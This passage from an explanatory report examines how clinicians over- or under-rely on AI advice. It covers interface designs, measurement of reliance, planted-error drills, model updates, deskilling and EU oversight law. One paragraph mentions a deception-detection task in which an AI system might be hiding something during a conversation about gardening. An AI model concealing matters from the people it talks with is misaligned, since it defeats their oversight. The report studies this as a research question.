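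The researchers then had the models write explanations at three lengths and with three levels of expressed certainty. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that explanations opened with a statement of uncertainty when confidence was low, people's estimates came closer to the model's own and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The overestimate may be larger or smaller in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 per cent of them, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects. The models are also old. But a hospital can easily apply both findings by keeping a chatbot's answers short and testing whether the answers that express doubt are wrong more often. If they aren't, the expressions of doubt will only make radiologists reject correct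 answers.

### Making people think before they accept

A designer can change when the advice appears instead of what it looks like. A cognitive forcing function is an interruption at the moment of decision, meant to make a person reason about the case. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them with 199 online participants. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained fewer. A simulated AI system listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with reasons. Some participants saw this immediately, with or without a confidence figure. In the forcing conditions, participants either had to click a button to see the advice, had to make their own choice first and could then change it, or had to wait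 30 seconds while the system displayed a message that it was processing the image. Another group had no AI.

Participants in the forcing conditions relied on wrong advice significantly less than those who saw the advice and explanation immediately, but they still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better without help. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which they found harder to use, liked less and trusted less. On average, the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so a hospital might see the least benefit among the staff who most need to slow down.

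*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, supports asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. It describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before deciding, and physicians deferred especially strongly when its explanation came first. But more deference doesn't always mean worse decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no clear difference to clinicians' overall scores.

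Answering first doesn't protect people from a persuasive machine, either. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had all committed to an answer before the model persuaded many of them to abandon it. Answering first can also make people cling to their own answer, as may have happened in the four clinical studies that found no synergy. Suppose answering first raises the share of right answers that the radiologist keeps by 10 points. She will still get fewer scans right than before if it lowers the share of the program's right answers that she adopts by more than about 6 points (100/170 of 10).

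Each design also takes time or attention. A 30-second delay on 1,000 scans adds more than eight hours, unless the radiologist reads the scan while she waits. If she has to answer first, she must read every scan in full, so she loses most of the time the program could save. Advice on demand is quicker, but it depends on her knowing when she needs help. In the example with clear and difficult scans, she would probably not click the button for the 25 clear scans on which she is confident but wrong.

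*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that interrupting people too much can increase their mental effort and make them perform worse. Radiologists who resent having to answer first may also enter anything just to see the advice. A hospital could require an answer first only for the scans where it matters most, such as those from a scanner on which the program often fails.

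### A traffic light for physicians

A nudge is a milder intervention that directs people's attention without delaying them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial in which planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases, along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that the physicians could choose to consult. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors serious enough to matter to a patient.

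In addition to the recommendations, a randomly chosen group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give them a realistic starting expectation. They also saw a rating of the recommendation for each case, displayed as a number and as a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

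Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

That figure combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it is compatible with quite different effects.

| Effect on the three cases with wrong advice | Effect on the three with right advice | Average |
|---|---|---|
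| +15.2 points | None | +7.6 |
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 |
| +20.2 points | −5.0 points | +7.6 |

In the last row, the nudge would have made physicians reject some good advice. This would matter a great deal in a clinic, where far fewer than half of a good model's recommendations should contain serious errors. If 5 per cent contained them, the nudge in the first row would raise the average score by less than 1 point, and the one in the last row would lower it by nearly 4.

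The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure added anything to the traffic light. It also tested the light on errors that the researchers had inserted, which three independent models can probably recognise more often than errors a language model makes by itself. Models tend to make the same mistakes, and when they do, the light would turn green for a wrong answer and make a physician more likely to accept it. A hospital should therefore test such a light on errors that the model has actually made.

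### Two suggestions or a set of subtasks

The machine can help in ways other than giving a single verdict. Xu and colleagues compared two, similar to those Shi and colleagues studied, on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. They focused on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, because a deferral process would send those to people.

In one condition, participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. In the other, the model split the question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and answered them. If its confidence in an answer was below 80 per cent, it referred that smaller question to the participant. It then combined all the answers into a final one.

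On the 122 test questions, unaided participants were right 28.4 per cent of the time and the model 37.7 per cent. With two suggestions, participants reached 38.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from questions the model answered correctly, where their accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

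Xu and colleagues interpret the difference between 17.4 and 5.3 as evidence of over-reliance, and report that subtasks did not produce the same pattern. In Shi and colleagues' study, accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell sharply with either kind of help. In Xu and colleagues' study, suggestions did not lower it. They mainly helped people accept right answers and did little to help them correct wrong ones, which is a weaker effect than leading people to follow errors they would otherwise have avoided.

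The advantage of subtasks is also hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues write in one place that participants saw the model's proposed answers to the subtasks and in another that they did not. If participants didn't see those answers, they had nothing to copy, and the absence of over-reliance is weak evidence about the effect of subtasks. The model also assembled the final answer, which therefore doesn't reflect only the participant's judgement.

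The effect of subtasks depended on whether the question could be divided. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that needed a web search, but fell by about 42 on a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy at detecting deception didn't change, because the model chose the wrong subtasks. Given a conversation in which an AI system might be hiding something while it talked about gardening, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice, and nobody had to consider whether the system was behaving suspiciously. These figures are rough because each of the eight datasets supplied only about 15 of the 122 questions.

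Suggestions worked best when they made checking easier, for example by giving a reader of a long text one specific claim to look for. When checking remained tedious, participants relied on wrong suggestions to avoid the work. Two possible diagnoses would be useful to the radiologist if one further test could distinguish them, but risky if she had to read up on both.

### Feedback on who was right

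All these displays concern the user's current case. Feedback comes afterwards and, over many cases, can teach users when to believe the machine. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback made students warier of an unreliable model but more easily misled by one that had previously been reliable.

Most experiments on joint decisions give people no chance to learn in this way. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. If the machine is wrong on 18 per cent of cases, a participant sees only five or six errors in such a session, and without feedback she doesn't know which ones they were.

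Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in at least some conditions, and they supplied 98 of the 370 results. The table shows average synergy as Hedges' $g$, with 95 per cent intervals.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that explanations are useful mainly when people can learn from results whether to believe them. If the radiologist finds out which marked spots were tumours, she can learn that the program's marks near the collarbone are usually old scars. Without the results, she can judge only how convincing a mark looks.

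This interpretation fits the finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations persuade people, but the evidence is weak. The most favourable average comes from 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study in the collection compared people with and without feedback on the same task, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other respects. But the direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other study features one at a time. In three studies with records of individual decisions, people learned to follow a better machine over time, but only when the task gave them useful signals about when the machine was right.

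Feedback in a hospital is slow and incomplete. A biopsy shows within days or weeks whether the program's mark was right, but a missed tumour may not be found for a year or more. The radiologist will see the program's false alarms much sooner than its misses, and so may become too suspicious of its marks and rely on it too much when it marks nothing.

The hospital can avoid this by letting her practise on old scans whose outcomes it knows and showing her the answer after each one. At four minutes a scan, 60 scans take four hours and include about 11 of the program's errors. If the program were wrong on only 5 scans in 1,000, a random set of 60 would probably contain no errors, so the hospital would have to add some. It should tell her this, or she will expect too many errors in her daily work.

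### Choosing between the designs

The choice depends on which error does the hospital more harm. If its records show that radiologists mostly override the AI's correct verdicts, making them answer first is likely to make things worse, while a design that persuades them may help. If they mostly accept wrong verdicts, a persuasive design risks making things worse. Some entries in the table come from a single experiment or from reasoning about how a design works.

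| Design | Error it can reduce | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the machine's answer | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Mark or link that makes the answer quick to check | Over-reliance on what the machine flags | Omission, if users look only where it points |
| Arguments for and against | Over-reliance | Under-reliance, if the machine is usually right |
| Confidence figure that is calibrated and discriminates | Both | Over-reliance on confident errors |
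| Short answers with honest expressions of doubt | Over-reliance | Under-reliance, if the doubt doesn't track errors |
| Person answers first | Over-reliance | Under-reliance, if she clings to her answer |
| Delay before the advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance, if she decides without waiting |
| Advice on demand | Over-reliance | Under-reliance, when she is wrong but sure |
| Traffic light from other models | Over-reliance | Over-reliance, when the models share an error |
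| Two suggested answers | Under-reliance | Over-reliance on the first suggestion |
| Subtasks | Errors on questions that divide cleanly | Omission, if no subtask covers the real question |
| Feedback on outcomes | Both | Over-reliance on a reliable machine's rare errors |

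## Testing whether reliance is sound before and during use

To choose between these designs, a hospital needs to know whether its radiologists more often follow wrong advice or reject right advice. It can find out from old scans before it introduces the program, and from daily work afterwards, if it records four things about each case:

1. the radiologist's answer before she sees the advice
2. the program's advice
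3. her final answer
4. the correct answer, once a biopsy or follow-up has established it.

A normal report contains only a person's final answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that the person's first answer shows what the advice changed. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), researchers can also use the first answer as a baseline to compare the person's results with advice to those of the person alone, the machine alone and the best possible use of what both know. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded a first answer.

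The hospital also needs the correct diagnosis for cases that were not flagged. If it checks only the patients who had a biopsy, it will find the false alarms but overlook most of the missed tumours.

### Sorting cases into eight patterns

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight patterns. Campagner and colleagues write them as three digits in that order. The table sorts the hospital's 1,000 scans by pattern for the radiologist who keeps half of her right answers when the program wrongly contradicts her ($k = 0.5$) and adopts 60 per cent of its right answers when she is wrong ($f = 0.6$).

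| Pattern | What happened | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right and she kept the answer | 650 |
| 110 | Both were right and she changed to a wrong answer | 0 |
| 101 | She rejected wrong advice | 50 |
| 100 | She gave up a right answer for wrong advice (over-reliance) | 50 |
| 011 | She adopted right advice | 102 |
| 010 | She rejected right advice (under-reliance) | 68 |
| 001 | Both were wrong and she found the right answer | 0 |
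| 000 | Both were wrong and she kept the answer | 80 |

The patterns that end in 1 add up to 802 right answers. The two shares come from the four patterns in the middle:

$$k = \frac{N_{101}}{N_{101}+N_{100}} = \frac{50}{100} \qquad f = \frac{N_{011}}{N_{011}+N_{010}} = \frac{102}{170}$$

Researchers call $k$ relative self-reliance and $f$ relative AI reliance. A hospital should keep the eight counts as well as the shares, because papers calculate "over-reliance" in different ways. The same radiologist could have any of these rates:

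| What counts as over-reliance | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she gave up, among those that wrong advice contradicted | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| The same, among all disagreements | 50 / 270 | 19% |
| The same, among all scans | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Final answers that match wrong advice, among all wrong advice | 130 / 180 | 72% |

The two shares also leave out the cases where she and the program agreed, which can matter. In the study of colorectal lesions that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians corrected 245 wrong answers on which they and the AI system had agreed, but changed 173 right ones to wrong ones. The net gain of 72 correct answers was a fifth of their total improvement over working alone.

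The hospital has to test for both good reliance and synergy, because either can occur without the other. Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if people adopt right advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. A radiologist who does each 60 per cent of the time meets this standard, but she gets 812 scans right and the program alone gets 820. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians rejected right advice 345 times and adopted it only 174 times, yet the clinicians and the program together still did better than either alone.

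### What agreement rates and trust questionnaires miss

A simpler test would count how often the radiologist agrees with the program, or how often she switches to its answer. Each measure appears in eight of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right, so very different radiologists can have identical figures.

| k | f | Final answer agrees with the program | Switches, out of 270 disagreements | Scans right |
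|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 88% | 152 | 902 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 88% | 152 | 802 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 88% | 152 | 702 |

Final accuracy, which 16 of the studies measured, is more useful but can still hide faulty reliance. A radiologist who catches none of the program's errors ($k = 0$) and adopts 89 per cent of its right answers also gets 802 scans right. If the program got worse, she would miss the additional errors too, and her accuracy would fall.

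A trust questionnaire is a less accurate test of whether reliance is sound. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour (a correlation of 0.43). Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, so a questionnaire may make the most careful users look the most distrustful.

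Even a direct measure of appropriate reliance can mislead if it combines how often people follow right advice with how often they override wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as a sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

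### How many cases a test needs

Only cases in which the radiologist was right and the program wrong provide information about $k$. To estimate it to within 10 points with 95 per cent confidence, the hospital needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

such cases. One scan in ten is of this kind, so she has to read about 960. At four minutes a scan, that is 64 hours of work.

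| Share to estimate | Useful cases per 1,000 scans | Scans needed |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 170 | 565 |
| $k$ | 100 | 960 |
| $k$ for missed tumours only, if they make up 30 of the 100 | 30 | 3,200 |
| $k$ with a better program that leaves her 20 errors to correct | 20 | 4,800 |

Comparing two displays takes far more cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in $k$ from 50 to 60 per cent, the hospital would need nearly 400 useful cases with each display. A trial with a few dozen cases can reveal a very bad display but can't show which of two decent ones is better.

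Several radiologists can share the reading. If eight of them contribute 12 useful cases each, the hospital learns the department's average, but not which radiologists sign off on everything. It will also need somewhat more than 96 cases in total, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

### Planting known errors

Testers need fewer scans if they plant errors by showing wrong advice on cases whose answers they already know. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* calls this a reliance drill. If the testers invent wrong verdicts for randomly chosen scans, the radiologist will be right on about 75 per cent of them unaided, so 128 planted errors provide 96 useful cases. Invented errors may be too easy to spot, so it is safer to reuse errors that the program made on old scans. But she misreads 80 of those 180 scans herself, so the testers need about 173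 errors to get 96 useful cases.

Planting errors saves work only because it makes them more common than usual. Mixing 173 real errors with enough correct advice to keep the normal error rate of 18 per cent would again require about 960 scans. In a set of 400, 43 per cent of the advice would be wrong, and the radiologist would soon notice. One compromise is to spread the errors over ordinary work. At 15 a month, a department would reach 173 in about a year, with little effect on the error rate each radiologist sees.

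Planting errors in old scans or written cases, as in the trial that gave physicians in Pakistan flawed recommendations, cannot harm patients. Planting an error in a real patient's care is harder to justify. The software would at least have to reveal the error before the radiologist could sign the report, and if that safeguard failed, a patient could go home with an untreated cancer. A radiologist who knows that some marks are fake may also mistake a strange but genuine one for a test and dismiss it. A hospital should therefore normally plant errors in old scans that it adds to the list for practice, and keep the errors out of patients' records.

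The hospital should also be honest with staff. It can tell them that it will sometimes deliberately show them wrong advice, without saying when, and explain each planted error as soon as they have answered. It should also say who will see the results. If managers use the results to discipline people, radiologists will have a reason to reject any doubtful advice, and the test will cause the under-reliance it was supposed to measure.

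People who know they are taking a test probably check more carefully, so an announced test measures what a radiologist can catch, which may be more than she usually catches. If she rejects 70 per cent of wrong advice in an announced session but only 50 per cent of the program's real errors during ordinary shifts, she evidently has the skill, and the hospital should look at her workload before sending her on a training course. If both figures are 50 per cent, she more likely needs better information about where the program fails. However, announcing a test may have little effect. Telling professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference to their errors.

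### Test designs that give the wrong answer

Some tests don't measure how well the machine performs alone, so they can show augmentation but not synergy. Testers who have recorded the advice and the correct answers can calculate the machine's score without another experiment.

Testing with an unrealistic error rate can reverse the choice between two displays. Suppose display A gives $k = 0.5$ and $f = 0.6$, and the more cautious display B gives $k = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$. The testers use 100 cases in which only the radiologist is right at first and 100 in which only the program is right.

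| | Test with 100 cases of each kind | The hospital's 270 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Display A | 110 right | 152 right |
| Display B | 120 right | 148 right |

B scores higher on the test, but A gives more right answers in the hospital, because right advice contradicts the radiologist more often there than wrong advice does. Testers who add extra errors to a test set should therefore measure the two shares and then apply them to the hospital's own numbers. This calculation still assumes that the radiologist is as vigilant in daily work as in the test, and people tend to become less vigilant when errors are rare.

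Many tests leave out errors of omission, because it is easier to record how people respond to advice than how they respond when none is given. If a program only marks suspicious spots, the hospital should record an unmarked scan as "no finding" and include tumours that the program didn't mark in the test. It should also calculate $k$ separately for false marks and missed tumours. Of the 100 scans on which only the radiologist was right at first, 70 might be false marks and 30 missed tumours. If she rejects 45 of the false marks but keeps to her own reading on only 5 of the missed tumours, $k$ is still 0.5 overall, but she resists 64 per cent of the errors of commission and 17 per cent of the errors of omission.

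People may cling to their first answer, so a two-step test that asks radiologists for an answer before showing them the advice may underestimate over-reliance if they will see the advice immediately in daily work. A hospital can check this by randomly assigning some radiologists to see the advice immediately and others to answer first, then comparing the two groups' final accuracy on the same scans, separately for right and wrong advice. If the groups' accuracy differs, the shares from the two-step test don't apply to normal use.

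Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or online workers and 7 used a simulated AI system. A hospital can reasonably take ideas for a display from these studies, but it has to measure $k$ and $f$ with its own staff and its own program.

### When an update breaks the user's expectations

Test results apply only to the version of the program that was tested. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and over a year she learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She continues to trust the system's predictions for these patients, and some of them get the wrong care.

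In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they sorted objects into defective and not defective with an AI system called Marvin. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

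After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Workers earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of error, for example if Marvin now failed only on small blue squares. If it introduced new errors, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. Their results later stabilised, so at least part of the harm came from the transition. The researchers had assigned the correct answers at random, so nobody could be an expert at this game, whereas a radiologist might notice some new errors from the image itself.

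Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

Researchers trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples, then trained new versions on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Every new version was more accurate overall, but the new versions got right only 40 to 76 per cent of the cases that the old ones had got right. Developers can raise this share by adding a penalty for new errors during training, and in these experiments a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) found that fitting the update to each user's experience can improve the trade-off between accuracy and avoiding new errors, though the benefit varied widely between users.

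A hospital can calculate the score before it accepts an update by running the new version on the scans it has kept. Suppose the new version gets 850 of the 1,000 scans right, up from 820, and its score is 0.95. It is still right on 779 of the scans the old version got right, corrects 71 old errors and makes 41 new ones. Radiologists need to know whether those 41 scans have anything in common. If they all come from the portable scanner, a short warning may be enough, but if they have no visible pattern, the hospital should repeat the reliance test.

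Between tests, a change in the agreement rate can warn of a problem. The rate is available every day, long before the correct answers are, though it doesn't measure the quality of anyone's decisions. If radiologists suddenly agree with the program on 95 per cent of scans instead of 88, either the program or their way of working has changed, and somebody should find out which.

### Whether people lose their unaided skill

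A radiologist who gets used to the program may become worse at reading scans without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software came into routine use.

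*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, and the researchers had expected a smaller effect.

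Without a comparison group, the study can't show that AI caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists trends over time, seasonal variation and differences between patients as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged similar caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are vulnerable, but a centre that did unusually well in the first three months partly by luck would probably do worse in the next three anyway.

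Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
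| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the study could have missed a decline. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall of about 5 points, close to the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and they had also gained more than a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

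The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they performed the unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when software was looking for polyps, a habit that could carry over to the next unaided examination. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have been at little risk of losing skill, because the AI hadn't improved their results and they may have paid it little attention. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, but there too it is difficult to separate the effect of AI from that of time.

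A hospital that records first answers already has a running measure of unaided skill. If the radiologist's first answers fall from 75 to 69 per cent right, the hospital would need about 425 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. She may read less carefully when she knows that the program's answer will follow, so the hospital should also have her read some scans without the program. If her first answers get worse but her readings without the program don't, she has probably kept her skill but is making less effort when she expects the program's answer.

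### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical ones. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, gives the main duty to the provider, usually the developer. The provider must supply the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system.

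These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start that August. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already need safety approval, 2 August 2028. The later date would probably apply to the radiologist's program.

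Awareness of automation bias is weak protection on its own, since planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan after they had taken a course on AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a related legal objection that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can warn about the bias in the manual, but only the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist has to read in an hour.

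The objection is a fair criticism of the clause on awareness but less so of Article 14 as a whole, which also requires an interface that makes effective oversight possible. The article gives no method for measuring effectiveness and sets no minimum. A signed statement that staff know about automation bias would show awareness at most. A hospital that wants to know whether its oversight works should measure what share of the program's errors its radiologists correct, including tumours it fails to mark.
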